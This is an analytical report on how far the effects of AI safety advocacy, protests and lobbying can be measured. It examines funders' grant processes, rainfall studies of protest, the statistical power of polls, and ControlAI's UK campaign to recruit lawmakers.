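# Can the impact of AI safety advocacy and movement-building be measured well enough to guide funding?

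## What does a funder need to know about advocacy, and how do funders decide now?

AI safety is the effort to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing very large-scale harm, including human extinction. Philanthropists fund much of this work, which falls into roughly four kinds. Technical research is the search for ways to make AI systems behave as their makers intend. Policy work produces governance papers, draft bills and advice to officials. Field-building brings people into AI safety careers through courses, fellowships and career advice. Public advocacy is meant to influence voters and lawmakers directly through marches, letter-writing drives, media campaigns and lobbying.

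The borders of advocacy are blurry (a think tank that briefs a senator's staff is doing both policy work and lobbying), but they matter for funding. A former employee of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that closed in 2025, put advocacy's share of AI safety funding below 3%. Some donors think that share is absurdly small. Others doubt that anyone can know enough about advocacy's effects to justify raising it.

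### From output to lower risk

An output is something an organisation does or directly produces, such as a briefing, a march or a signature. An outcome is a change that the output is meant to cause, such as a shift in opinion, a vote or a law. For a briefing to make the world safer, a congressional aide has to take an interest, the aide's boss has to sponsor a bill, the bill has to pass, the law has to change what AI companies do, and that change has to lower the risk. An organisation's account of these steps is called its theory of change.

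The Center for AI Policy had solid evidence of its activities and early results, but much less of its overall effect. In two years, on roughly $2 million, it held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff and eight briefings that reached over 150 of them. Three offices accepted its edits to their draft bills. The same former employee said that nobody at the Center really knew whether the work had made a difference overall.

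What a funder wants is the counterfactual impact per dollar, that is, the difference between what happens with the grant and what would have happened without it:

*(probability of the outcome with the grant − probability without it) × value of the outcome ÷ cost*

Suppose a $1 million campaign raises a law's chance of passing from 10% to 11%, and the funder would pay $500 million for the law to pass. The added percentage point is worth $5 million, so the grant returns $5 per dollar spent. If the campaign adds only 0.1 percentage points, the grant returns 50 cents per dollar. The funding decision therefore depends on a difference in probability that is very hard to detect.

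Suppose the law passes. The funder learns almost nothing about whether the campaign raised its chance from 10% to 11%, because passage is only 1.1 times as likely if the campaign worked as if it did nothing. A funder who was 50% confident that the campaign worked should move to about 52%. If a successful campaign would have doubled the chance to 20%, passage would be twice as likely and the funder should move to 67%. In the 11% case, the funder learns even less if the law fails, because the chance of failure is 89% if the campaign worked and 90% if it did nothing.

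Collecting more cases is not a practical way to fix this method. By the usual standards of a statistical trial, distinguishing 11% from 10% requires nearly 15,000 laws with a campaign and as many without. Even distinguishing 20% from 10% requires about 200 of each, far more AI laws than any legislature will produce.

Funders therefore have to look at the steps inside the chain, where a single observation can be stronger evidence. Suppose an unusual clause from a group's memo appears in a bill. If that had a 60% chance of happening when the bill's drafters used the memo and a 2% chance when they never saw it, the match favours the first explanation by 30 to 1. But this is evidence of influence over only one clause. Evidence closer to a group's output is better for identifying the cause but less informative about the risk from AI.

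Donors decide about the marginal dollar, the next one given, and its effect may differ a good deal from the average effect of earlier dollars. For example, a group's first lobbyist may add more access to policymakers than its tenth. If another donor would have funded the work anyway, the grant mostly frees that donor's money for something else.

### Coefficient Giving: hits and investigations

Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It describes its approach as hits-based giving, which means accepting that most of its riskier grants may achieve little, provided that a few achieve enough to make up for the rest. If nine of ten equal grants return nothing and the tenth returns a hundred times its cost, the portfolio returns ten times its cost. The reasoning is sound, and it suits policy work, where successes are rare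 but large. It also means that a failed grant doesn't prove bad judgement, so the funder learns slowly from its record.

The funder relies on grant investigations instead of measured results. A staff member reads the proposal, questions the applicant and people who know the work, and writes up the case for and against the grant, often with probability forecasts. For AI governance grants, the funder has published six considerations: the theory of change, track record, strategic judgement, awareness of risks, cost-effectiveness and scale. It weighs them "holistically", with no stated points or weights.

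Open Philanthropy funds some advocacy. The grants it listed up to mid-2025 include $2,320,000 to Global Shield for "Global Catastrophic Risks Advocacy", compared with $2,995,207 to the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. It sets a higher bar for outright lobbying groups. When it turned down the Center for AI Policy, it explained that donations to such groups (501(c)(4) organisations under US tax law) get worse tax treatment and are more politically sensitive, so money for them is scarce. It credited the Center with good policy thinking and some traction but doubted its political skill. The letter mentioned "counterfactual impact" but gave no estimate of it.

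### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) advises Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and sometimes other donors. Its S-process, short for "simulation process", lets a donor draw on several advisers without requiring them to agree. SFF's funding rounds have grown with the field, from $2.01 million in late 2019 to $34.92 million in 2025, according to the fund's own tally in *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*.

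An applicant first needs a small advance, a Speculation Grant, to be sure of consideration, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The rest runs as the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) set it out:

1. Each adviser, or "recommender", draws a curve for every application showing how much good the next dollar would do at each level of funding.
2. An algorithm goes round the recommenders in turn, and on each turn sends some money where that recommender's curves put the highest value.
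3. The recommenders meet, vote on which applications to discuss, argue, and redraw their curves until the last meeting ends.
4. The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders themselves, which settle how much money follows each one's judgement.
5. The funder may then adjust the final sums by hand.

An invented example shows how this affects a disputed advocacy group. The funder trusts two recommenders, Ann and Ben, with $100,000 each. The figures are the value each recommender puts on the next dollar, which falls in a straight line as a group receives more money.

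| | Protest group, first dollar | Protest group, after $100,000 | Research lab, first dollar | Research lab, after $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Ben | 0 | 0 | 8 | 6 |

Ann's curve for the protest group stays above her curve for the lab throughout, so she gives the group all of her $100,000. Ben gives all of his $100,000 to the lab. A committee that averaged their curves and spent the same $200,000 would give the protest group $50,000 and the lab $150,000, because at that split it would value the next dollar equally for either applicant. If the funder instead gave Ann $150,000 to allocate and Ben $50,000, the protest group would get about $133,000.

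SFF designed the system this way to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) breaks each sum down by panel. Encode, an AI policy advocacy group, was due $516,000. The six recommenders on the main panel accounted for $12,000 of that, and the three on a panel concerned with freedom accounted for $504,000. A simulated recommender that SFF added that year, whose curves average everyone else's, gave Encode nothing. With the same record but a different panel, Encode might have received next to nothing.

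The S-process specifies exactly how recommenders' curves become grants, but it lets the recommenders decide what evidence to base the curves on. They read applications, make calls and ask people they trust. According to the Center for AI Policy's account of the anonymous comments it received, one recommender had mainly deferred to people in Washington, some thought that other groups had caused more "counterfactual policy changes" but did not name the changes, and none cited a figure.

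The Survival and Flourishing Fund considers what additional money would achieve, which too few funders do. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists where other donors' money could still do good beyond the amounts Tallinn was providing.

### Individual donors' guides

People who give tens of thousands of dollars a year have no staff to investigate organisations for them. A few do the research themselves and publish it. One donor reviewed 28 organisations in November 2024, spending an hour or two on each and stopping at the first good reason not to give. The donor returned to the exercise a year later.

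The 2024 guide is based mostly on what organisations publish. The donor considered whether a group says openly that AI could cause extinction, whether its proposals are concrete enough to be wrong, and whether it needs the money. The donor counted Open Philanthropy's support against a group, believing that the funder had poor judgement on AI policy and avoided anyone who opposed the AI companies. A rough quantitative model favoured policy over technical research by about three to one, though the donor admitted choosing policy before building the model. The donor planned to give $30,000 of $40,000 to PauseAI US, which organises protests and lobbies for a halt to the most advanced AI development.

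In 2025 the donor planned to give PauseAI US the full $40,000. Institutional funders mostly avoided protest groups, so an additional dollar there looked unusually valuable. A review of the research on protest had made the donor more confident that peaceful demonstrations help, though the studies covered nationwide protests much bigger than PauseAI's. PauseAI US was also running letter-writing campaigns to Congress that, as far as the donor could tell, no other group was running. Its lobbying was easy to understand because it talked about extinction and asked for a pause, while other groups might be following subtler strategies that an outsider could not follow. The protests had produced no large visible effect in the past year, which the donor counted as weak evidence against them.

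This reasoning is careful, but very little of it concerns measured effects. Neglect makes the next dollar more valuable only if the work has some effect. Preferring groups that outsiders can assess also tilts a donor towards public campaigning and away from private lobbying, which may be better or worse. The donor saw this problem and said that some imaginable political advocacy would be a better choice than protest if one could identify it.

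### The Center for AI Policy's complaint

In June 2025, the executive director of the Center for AI Policy published the most detailed attack on how funders decide. Funders had turned the director down, and the group had run out of money and stopped work. The director plainly had a stake in the argument, but had also spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services in American counties, experience that most AI safety funders lack.

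The main criticism was that funders judge AI governance grants by instinct, with no written rubric that assigns points to stated criteria. Open Philanthropy's refusal contained no scores. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, wrote only that it saw more promising opportunities than its donors could fund. The part-time managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, a pooled fund, score applications from −5 to +5 and fund those whose average clears a threshold, but they have no shared criteria for assigning scores. By contrast, applicants in the homelessness competitions knew in advance that a programme could earn up to eight points for delivering the apartments it had promised.

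This description is a little too strong, because Open Philanthropy's six considerations are written down, though there was no way to tell how it had applied them. The rubric would only partly fix that. A county that counts apartments is very nearly measuring the outcome, because a person in an apartment is no longer on the street. A rubric for AI advocacy would count meetings, edits and press mentions, which are early steps that may not lead to the outcome a funder wants. One funder objected that groups would respond by booking hundreds of pointless meetings. The director proposed scoring the quality of meetings too, and letting funders overrule the total as long as they wrote down why. The rubric would then be useful mainly as a record that somebody could later compare with events, which seems right even if the points themselves are crude.

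The other charge is harder to dismiss. Funders who hesitate over advocacy because they cannot measure its impact still readily fund governance papers, and they cannot measure the impact of those either. Citations are an output, like meetings, and do not show who is supposed to read a paper, what that reader will do differently, or why that would lower the risk. So the difficulty of measurement cannot by itself explain a preference for research. Nor does it support the director's conclusion that funders unable to rank grants should back every plausible advocacy group. That conclusion depends on a belief about how politics works, which needs its own evidence.

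Funders have a reason to treat research and advocacy differently. A failed paper wastes its author's time, but a failed campaign can leave things worse than before, by turning AI safety into one party's cause or by locking in a bad law. Suppose a campaign has a 5% chance of gaining 100 units of good, which makes it worth 5 units. If it also has a 3% chance of losing 100, it is worth 2 units, and if that chance is 6%, it is worth −1. No funder can tell 3% from 6% by looking at an application. Advocates reply that AI was going to enter party politics with or without them, so their campaigns should be compared with a political fight in which nobody careful takes part. Research that fails to make AI safe can also do harm, since some of it makes AI systems more useful and may speed up their development.

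The Center's closure settles little of this. SFF had given it $288,000 in 2024, so not every funder refused. The former employee later conceded that the group had hired too fast, put people in unsuitable jobs and lost two founding members early amid disagreements about direction. People who knew the funding scene said these failings mattered more than any general dislike of advocacy.

### Where the money has gone since 2023

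Grant lists show what funders are willing to support better than their letters do. The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes its grants by round, and a selection of them shows that funding for two kinds of advocacy changed differently across rounds. The 2023 sums in the middle column came through Lightspeed Grants, a parallel programme whose largest funder was Tallinn.

| S-process round | Protest and moratorium campaigns | Lobbying and polling groups |
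|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | Holly Elmore's moratorium campaign $88,900; Colbourn AGI Moratorium $30,000; PauseAI $20,000 | Center for AI Safety Action Fund $420,000 |
| 2024 | none | Center for AI Safety Action Fund $1,621,000; Center for AI Policy $288,000; AI Policy Institute $142,000; Encode $50,000 |
| 2025 | none | AI Policy Institute $1,635,000; Center for AI Safety Action Fund $772,000; Encode $516,000 |
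| 2026 | PauseAI Global $1,497,000; PauseAI Deutschland $38,000 | none of these four |

Up to 2025, SFF increased its funding for lobbying and polling groups but stopped funding protest campaigns. In 2023 the protest campaigns received a total of $138,900, under 1% of what SFF and Lightspeed recommended in that half-year. The S-process rounds then gave them nothing for two years, while funding from the same rounds for the listed lobbying and polling groups rose from $420,000 to about $2.1 million and then $2.9 million. PauseAI US, which Elmore went on to lead, sought small donations on the fundraising site Manifund, complaining that "SFF main round did us dirty!"

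The 2026 round reversed that. PauseAI Global's award is larger than the AI Futures Project's $1,305,000, and about eleven times what all three protest campaigns got in 2023. PauseAI US is still missing from the list, as are the lobbying and polling groups from earlier years. However, SFF may still add grants, and a group may be absent only because it did not apply.

Nearly a third of PauseAI Global's money, $480,000, came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who joined Tallinn as a second funder in SFF's 2026 round. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are behind Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money. Their fortune had mostly reached AI safety through Coefficient Giving's investigations. It now also reaches the field through SFF's recommenders, and some of it has gone to protesters. No published study of PauseAI's effects accompanied the change.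 SFF can fund a group that only one enthusiast supports, so a new panel or a new funder could explain it.

*EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the 2026 announcement of a new pooled fund, anticipates a large increase in giving and argues for spending early, because organisations need small grants now to be able to use large ones later. As evidence of the increase, it cites Coefficient Giving's decision to add $825 million to its 2026 support for charities recommended by GiveWell, a global health evaluator. Coefficient Giving made that decision partly because it expects Good Ventures and other funders to give more in future. None of the $825 million is for AI, and nobody has said how much of the coming money will go to advocacy. If much of it does, advocacy will be less neglected, which will weaken the argument that led a small donor to PauseAI US.

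## Do protests change opinion, and would a backfire show?

Protests tend to happen where people already agree with the protesters. A county that held a big rally and then voted the protesters' way might have voted that way regardless, and statistical adjustments for income, race or past votes never fully rule this out. A few researchers have addressed the problem by using the weather, which affects turnout at a protest but should be unrelated to local opinion. Their studies are the best evidence that protest changes anything, and they made the donor who chose PauseAI US more confident in that choice.

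### Social Change Lab's ratings

Social Change Lab, a nonprofit that studies social movements, spent six months researching the effects of protest and published its results in 2022. Its *Protest Outcomes Literature Review* gives a confidence level for each finding.

| Confidence | Protest movements can... |
|---|---|
| Strong | have significant short-term impacts; achieve intended outcomes in North America and Western Europe |
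| Medium | shift voting by 2–5%; shift public opinion by up to 10%; influence public debate |
| Low | influence policy; influence policymakers' beliefs; succeed in the Global South; have significant long-term impacts |

Social Change Lab deliberately studied unusually influential movements, mostly with at least 1,000 active participants, and it believes that most protest movements achieve little. The "strong" rating therefore means that some protests have clearly worked, not that a new movement is likely to. The findings about policy, which matter most to a donor who wants AI laws, get the lowest rating.

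The ratings come from counting studies, a rule that Social Change Lab had used in *Initial research on social movements and protest* (2022). Seven or more supporting studies count as strong confidence, and three to six as medium. A critic objected that a thousand studies of a useless intervention would produce about 50 positive results by chance. Social Change Lab replied that it had looked for evidence on both sides. Of the five sound studies it found on voting, four showed positive effects, and the fifth showed them in some contexts. That reply is fair for published studies, but it doesn't account for unpublished null results.

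Social Change Lab also questioned 120 academics for its *Expert survey on social movements and protest*. According to Apollo Academic Surveys' *Social Change and Protests* (2023), 69% thought disruptive tactics were effective for issues with high public awareness and support, such as climate change. Only 30% thought so for well-known issues with little support, such as opposition to vaccines. AI safety could belong to either group, because people who want slower AI development may not want a complete halt. Several of the academics complained that they could not generalise without knowing the cause and the country.

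### Using rain to isolate a protest's effect

Suppose two counties have the same chance of rain on a given April day, but it rains in only one, and fewer people protest there. If the dry county later votes differently, and rain could not have affected the vote in any other way, the difference in protest turnout is the likely reason.

*Do Political Protests Matter* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) applied this to the Tea Party, a conservative American movement that drew between 440,000 and 810,000 people to more than 500 rallies on 15 April 2009. In the 2010 elections to the House of Representatives, the Republican share of the vote was 1.55 points higher in counties where the rally day was dry. Democratic votes barely changed, so the rallies seem to have brought out extra Republican voters without converting many Democrats. Members of Congress from districts that were dry that day also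 voted a little more conservatively.

If rain affected the vote only by keeping people away from the rallies, each extra protester produced 12.59 extra Republican votes, with a 95% range of roughly 4 to 21. That is a large effect for a one-day event, and Madestam and colleagues think it arose because the rallies built local groups that kept recruiting and campaigning until the election. They also found that rained-out rallies got less newspaper coverage, so some of the votes attributed to extra protesters may have come from the coverage instead.

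A placebo test checks that a method finds no effect where none can exist. Madestam and colleagues reran their analysis using rain on other April days between 1980 and 2008, when there was no Tea Party rally to disrupt. None of those days produced a combined effect as large as the one they found for the day of the rallies.

In *Every Day is Earth Day*, Hungerman and Moorthy (2021) studied the first Earth Day, 22 April 1970, when 20 to 25 million Americans joined marches, clean-ups and teach-ins. Ten to twenty years later, people in places where it had rained that day were less supportive of environmental spending, and babies born there had more congenital abnormalities. Rain on other days that April generally did not predict these outcomes. Hungerman said on the American Economic Association's podcast that the size and persistence of the effects surprised him.

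The Earth Day results are surprising because, in an earlier draft, Hungerman and Moorthy (2020) estimated that a typical swing in rainfall lowered participation by only about one percentage point. Either Earth Day had a remarkably large effect, or rain weakened it in ways that attendance figures don't capture, for instance by shortening events and reducing local news coverage. If the results are right, though, a funder who evaluated Earth Day after a two-year grant would have missed most of the benefit.

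### Pooling the studies

In April 2025 the donor published a re-analysis of the weather studies, and disclosed having given to PauseAI US in 2024 and preferring to find that protests work. The figures below are differences between places with good and bad weather.

| Protest | Outcome | Difference (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea Party, 2009 | Republican vote share | 1.55 | 0.69 |
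| Women's March, 2017 | Vote share of female candidates | 2.48 | 0.64 |
| Earth Day, 1970 | Support for environmental spending | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Black Lives Matter, 2020 (left out of the pool) | Democratic vote share | 2.7 | 1.2 |

The pooled gain is 1.59 points, with a standard error of 0.48. It averages some rather different measures, since the Earth Day figure uses a survey answer as a proxy for a vote.

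The donor dropped the Black Lives Matter study, by Klein Teeselink and Melios (2021), because it failed its placebo test. Rain in six of nine comparison periods also predicted the 2020 vote. Rain in the fortnight of 29 April, a month before the protests began, predicted it almost as well as rain during them. Klein Teeselink and Melios suggest that this is because wet springs are often followed by wet Junes. They may be right, but something other than protest could still link rain to votes. Including the study would have raised the pooled gain to 1.71 points, so the donor did not drop it to make the gain look larger.

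Journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. To allow for this, the donor added an imaginary null study of equal precision for each real one and pooled the results again. The estimated gain fell to 0.80 points, with a standard error of 0.41, which is only just distinguishable from zero. But adding a zero for every real result would halve almost any average. The exercise shows that the finding is fragile, but it doesn't estimate how many null results are missing.

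Gethin and Pons (2024), in *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests*, offer a better check. They studied the 14 big waves, famous or not, that they identified in a database of nearly all US protests between 2017 and 2022. They looked at what changed after each wave began and whether it changed more where the protests were bigger. The protests set off a great deal of internet activity but had minimal effects on policy views, votes or legislation. The exception was the Black Lives Matter protests after the killing of George Floyd, which increased support for the Democrats. An earlier version, *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States* (2024), described the other results on opinion and voting as "precise null effects", meaning that the data were good enough to rule out large effects.

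This method establishes cause less reliably than the rainfall method, and it would miss slow effects like Earth Day's. But it is the better guide for a donor, who can't know in advance whether a movement will have effects like the Tea Party's. One clear success in 14 also fits Social Change Lab's view that most movements achieve little. The donor is 90% confident that protests work "in certain contexts", which is compatible with these findings but is little evidence about AI.

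### From the Tea Party to AI

The largest AI safety march that PauseAI had reported by mid-2026 drew about 300 people. At 12.59 votes per protester, that is 3,777 votes, or about 0.01% of the total in a country where 30 million people vote. No poll could detect an effect that small. The effect may be even smaller, because Madestam and colleagues' estimate of the Tea Party's national effect, 3.2 to 5.8 million votes, works out at about seven votes per protester.

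A single march is limited less by its size than by being held in only one place. Counties with Tea Party rallies had 815 protesters on average, so a crowd of 300 would not have been unusual. But 542 counties had rallies on the same day, which made them national news and gave researchers hundreds of places to compare. A march in one city offers no such comparison, whether or not it rains. Tea Party supporters could also act on their anger by voting Republican, while someone who leaves an AI march convinced that development must stop has no major party to vote for.

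Advocates reply that every mass movement was once small, and that early protests are meant to build later ones. The Tea Party provides some evidence for this. For every 100 extra protesters at a rally in 2009, about 79 extra turned up locally in 2010. That is impressive persistence, but protests sustained by this effect alone would shrink over time. If AI protests behave similarly, their growth will have to come mostly from something else, such as alarming news about AI.

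### What polls can and can't show

Two polls of 1,000 people each have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 6 percentage points, at the usual 5% significance threshold, on a question that divides people evenly. Detecting a 1-point shift with the same reliability takes about 39,000 people in each poll, because halving the shift quadruples the sample required. One percent of American adults is more than two million people, so a campaign could persuade that many without causing a shift that an ordinary poll could reliably detect.

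Polls can detect larger changes, and they show that many Americans are worried about AI. In AP-NORC's *Most Adults Think AI Is Developing Too Fast* (October 2026), 64% of US adults said that AI is developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. *No Matter How You Ask, More Americans Are Negative than Positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in every one. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

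Opinion polls don't show who changed people's minds. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. PauseAI began in those months, but ChatGPT also became famous and OpenAI released GPT-4. By June 2025, after nearly two more years of campaigning, Pew's figure was 50%. Nobody knows what the figure would have been without the advocates, so these polls don't justify crediting them with the rise or blaming them for the plateau.

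The 2026 polls are even harder to interpret because people at the AI companies also raised the idea of slowing AI development. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter, more than 1,100 AI company employees asked the US government to support work on tools for slowing it. In September the head of Anthropic called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call, as Axios reported in *AI Leaders Beg* (December 2026). AP-NORC published its poll a few weeks later, so even people who had never heard of PauseAI had other reasons to answer "too fast".

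Advocates can fairly say that their own work may have contributed to these other causes. If years of campaigning helped make it respectable for a chief executive to ask for a slowdown, then an analysis that subtracts the effect of the executive's words also removes some of the advocates' effect. That could well be true, but national polls cannot confirm it. To find out, a group could randomly choose which cities get a campaign first and poll all of them before and after.

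### Testing messages at random

Message tests isolate the effect of a campaign's message by randomly assigning people to read either that message or something neutral. Both groups are exposed to the same week's AI news, so a difference between their answers comes from the message or from chance.

*Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments of this kind with 10,800 people. Headlines about AI catastrophe made readers more concerned about catastrophe, but did not make them less concerned about the harms AI is causing now. This is evidence against the argument, made by some critics of AI safety, that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms.

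Experiments on protest have had similar results. Orazani and colleagues (2021) combined 16 studies, nearly all of them experiments, and found that news stories about nonviolent protests increased support for the cause. The average effect was 0.39 standard deviations in published studies and 0.22 in unpublished ones, so the published studies may overstate the effect.

A message test measures a message's effect on people who have just been made to read it. Outside the laboratory, most people never see the message, opponents reply to it, and its effect may fade within days. Suppose a video raises support for AI regulation by 5 points among its viewers, and 2% of the public watch it. National support would rise by 0.1 points, and detecting that would take two polls of almost four million people each. Message tests are useful for choosing between slogans and catching ones that put people off,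 but they can't show that a campaign changed national opinion, let alone the law.

### Would a backfire show?

If a march of 300 people lost its cause 12.59 votes per protester, the loss would be as hard to detect as a gain of the same size. The absence of any measured backlash is therefore only weak evidence that marches do no harm.

The best evidence of backfire concerns violence. Wasow (2020), in *Agenda Seeding*, studied 137 violent protests that followed the assassination of Martin Luther King in April 1968. Using rainfall in the week after King's death, Wasow estimated that the protests reduced the Democratic vote share in counties that were at least 90% white by 5.6 to 7.9 points in that year's presidential election. Rain before the assassination, or later in April when there were few protests, had no significant effect. The donor's re-analysis uses 5.56 points (standard error 2.48)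 as the loss among white voters.

Comparing this loss with the 1.59-point gain doesn't show that violence hurts more than peaceful protest helps, because the two figures measure different things. The loss is the effect of living near a violent protest, while the gain is the effect of good weather, which isn't the full effect of protest because some people protest in the rain. Wasow's comparisons that don't use rainfall put the loss at only 1.6 to 1.8 points. The political scientist Ryan Enos warned in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that the 1960s riots were far more destructive than recent unrest and happened near a peak of racial tension.

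Gethin and Pons found that protests generally caused no political backlash unless they turned violent. Social Change Lab polled the British public around a series of disruptive climate protests. Only 18% of people supported the protests, but support for climate policy did not fall, which suggests that people can dislike protesters without turning against their cause. A critic replied that respondents might have hidden a backlash by giving the answer that sounded respectable.

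**Polarisation by party** could happen without changing the national average. If Democrats became 6 points more favourable to AI regulation and Republicans 6 points less, the two shifts would cancel out in a national poll. Polls are also worse at detecting a split than an overall shift. With 1,000 people per poll, divided equally between the parties, the gap between them has to change by about 12.5 points for the polls to detect it reliably. *The Opinion-Mobilizing Effect of Social Protest against Police Violence* reports an uneven response to the Floyd protests, which quickly lowered approval of the police among liberals and people with little racial prejudice. In AP-NORC's poll, majorities of both parties thought AI was developing too fast, so there was no complete split by late 2026, though a smaller one could have been growing. A message test with about 4,000 people in each group could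 detect a 6-point difference between the parties' reactions, and would be an inexpensive precaution before a national campaign.

**Radical-flank effects** are the effects of a movement's most extreme members on its moderates. Critics fear that doomsday chants outside an AI company's office make every AI safety researcher look like a crank. Advocates expect a demand for a total halt to make a demand for safety testing sound modest. Wasow's study found that voters punished the Democrats for violence the party had not committed, so extreme members can harm moderates, but peaceful marches are very different from violence. Polls about AI in general cannot show which effect occurs, so a researcher would have to measure how people regard a moderate group after hearing about the radical one.

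**Co-option** happens when other interests take over a movement's agenda. One critic of PauseAI worried that an alliance with artists, environmentalists and campaigners against bias would end up fighting image generators or supporting rules that entrench the largest companies. This might look like success in a poll, because support for "regulating AI" would rise. Co-option would be visible in the text of bills and in what the group asks lawmakers for. PauseAI US is open about its lobbying, which is a decent answer to this concern. Advocates could add that few causes have won a majority without allies who wanted something slightly different.

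**Lost allies** would be the hardest harm for an outsider to see. Protesters have chanted that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind are reckless, and one critic called this juvenile and likely to burn bridges that policy experts need. Another compared PauseAI to amateurs wandering onto the pitch during a professional football match. Defenders replied that "reckless" is mild for a protest chant, and that the professionals weren't trying to score. The critic insisted that they were but couldn't say more, and a defender answered that the secrecy was part of the problem. Donors cannot check either side's claims, because they are about private conversations. But few people are involved, so a funder could ask congressional aides and company staff, in confidence, whether the protests had changed whom they were willing to meet.

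## What do counts of lawmakers, emails and pledges prove?

An advocacy group too small to shift a national poll can still count the lawmakers who have publicly endorsed its cause. ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans), has kept better counts than most. Its UK campaign is a good test of how useful such counts are as evidence.

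### From cold email to Parliament

ControlAI started with cold outreach to every lawmaker in the UK, according to Andrea (2026), who works there. Its staff brief those who accept a meeting on the risk of human extinction, then ask them to sign a short statement. The statement says that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security" and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. ControlAI then encourages signatories to speak publicly and to act in Parliament. The forum user lgonza and a co-author compared the campaign with eight others and give its results up to 5 May 2026.

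| Step | Count |
|---|---|
| Briefing | more than 160 meetings |
| Signature | 125 lawmakers |
| Public statement | 20 statements on extinction risk |
| Parliamentary action | two House of Lords debates; one amendment with 11 co-sponsors |
| Law | none |

About three full-time staff did this work. About 48.5% of the lawmakers who had not backed the campaign before their meeting signed the statement. That is a surprisingly high rate for a statement that mentions extinction in its first sentence. The first MPs and staff ControlAI showed it to predicted that nobody would sign anything containing that word.

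The 48.5% rate does not measure how a briefing affects a typical lawmaker, though. People who accept a meeting about superintelligence are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the email, and the 125 signatories make up only about 9% of UK parliamentarians. The briefings also don't seem to account for every signature. Even if all 160 meetings had been with different lawmakers who had yet to sign, they would have produced about 78 signatures at that rate. Most of the other signatories presumably signed by email or before their meeting began.

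Emails from the public are easier to generate and harder to interpret. Andrea reports that by January 2026, about 30,000 people had used ControlAI's online tools to send more than 160,000 messages to US and UK lawmakers, or about five each. British subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list have sent over 10,000 emails, which lgonza credits with five to ten signatures. That is at least 1,000 emails per signature, though some emails may have made a lawmaker more willing to accept a briefing.

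ControlAI's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, still reports "over 125" supporters in the UK and more than 30 in Canada. The supporters' actions since May are more informative than the total.

The amendment, NC12, was the campaign's most concrete result. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, drafted it with the group's input and tabled it in March 2026 as an addition to a government bill on cyber security. NC12, as published in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), would have let ministers take powers to shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency that posed a catastrophic risk. Ministers would also have had to report every six months on possible causes of such emergencies, including "superintelligent AI". MPs debated the bill on 16 June and voted down three other amendments, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber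 Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). NC12 did not come to a vote, and the bill passed the Commons.

In September Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, signed a letter asking the prime minister to back it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government said it did not support the bill, and bills introduced this way seldom become law. But a ban is a bigger request than regulation, so the letter is better evidence of firm support than another 70 names on the original statement would have been.

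### The comparison with eight campaigns

lgonza and the co-author concluded that ControlAI's outreach is among the fastest and most efficient in recent British politics, and that funding it would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk from superintelligence. They belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found, and they let ControlAI comment on a draft. They disclosed all of this and published their figures, so anyone can redo the sums. The table divides each campaign's recruits by its length and by its parliamentary staff.

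| Campaign | What lawmakers did | Recruits per year | Per parliamentary staff member per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | signed a statement on superintelligence | 94 | 31 |
| Zero Hour | backed a climate and nature bill | 45 | 22–45 |
| People's Pledge | backed a referendum on EU membership | 87 | 17–29 |
| The Big Ask | signed a motion for a climate law | 118 | 6–12 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | signed letters against net-zero policies | 17 | 8–33 |
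| Conservative Environment Network | joined a caucus | 9 | 2–3 |

The other three campaigns are too different to rank. One recruited local councillors, one collected pledges from voters, and one counted members of parliamentary groups built up over 40 years.

ControlAI clearly recruited fast with few staff. But lgonza's claim that it got more signatures per staff member than Zero Hour doesn't follow from these numbers, because Zero Hour may have had only one person on parliamentary work. ControlAI's lead would also disappear if the table counted only MPs. About 46 of its signatories were MPs, and the rest were peers or members of the devolved legislatures. That is 35 MPs a year, the same as Zero Hour and well under half the rate of the People's Pledge. ControlAI's staff have also said that their first briefings were in September 2024, not December, which would cut its overall rate from 94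 a year to 75.

Averages like these put long campaigns at a disadvantage, because the most sympathetic lawmakers tend to sign first. Comparing each campaign's first 16 months would be fairer.

The campaigns also ask for different commitments. The Big Ask's supporters only had to add their names to a parliamentary motion, and the Conservative Environment Network asks MPs to endorse broad principles. lgonza rates ControlAI's request as demanding, which is right about the statement's use of the word "extinction". The policy in the statement is milder. It calls on the government to deliver binding regulation it had already promised, so a Labour MP could sign without opposing the party's position.

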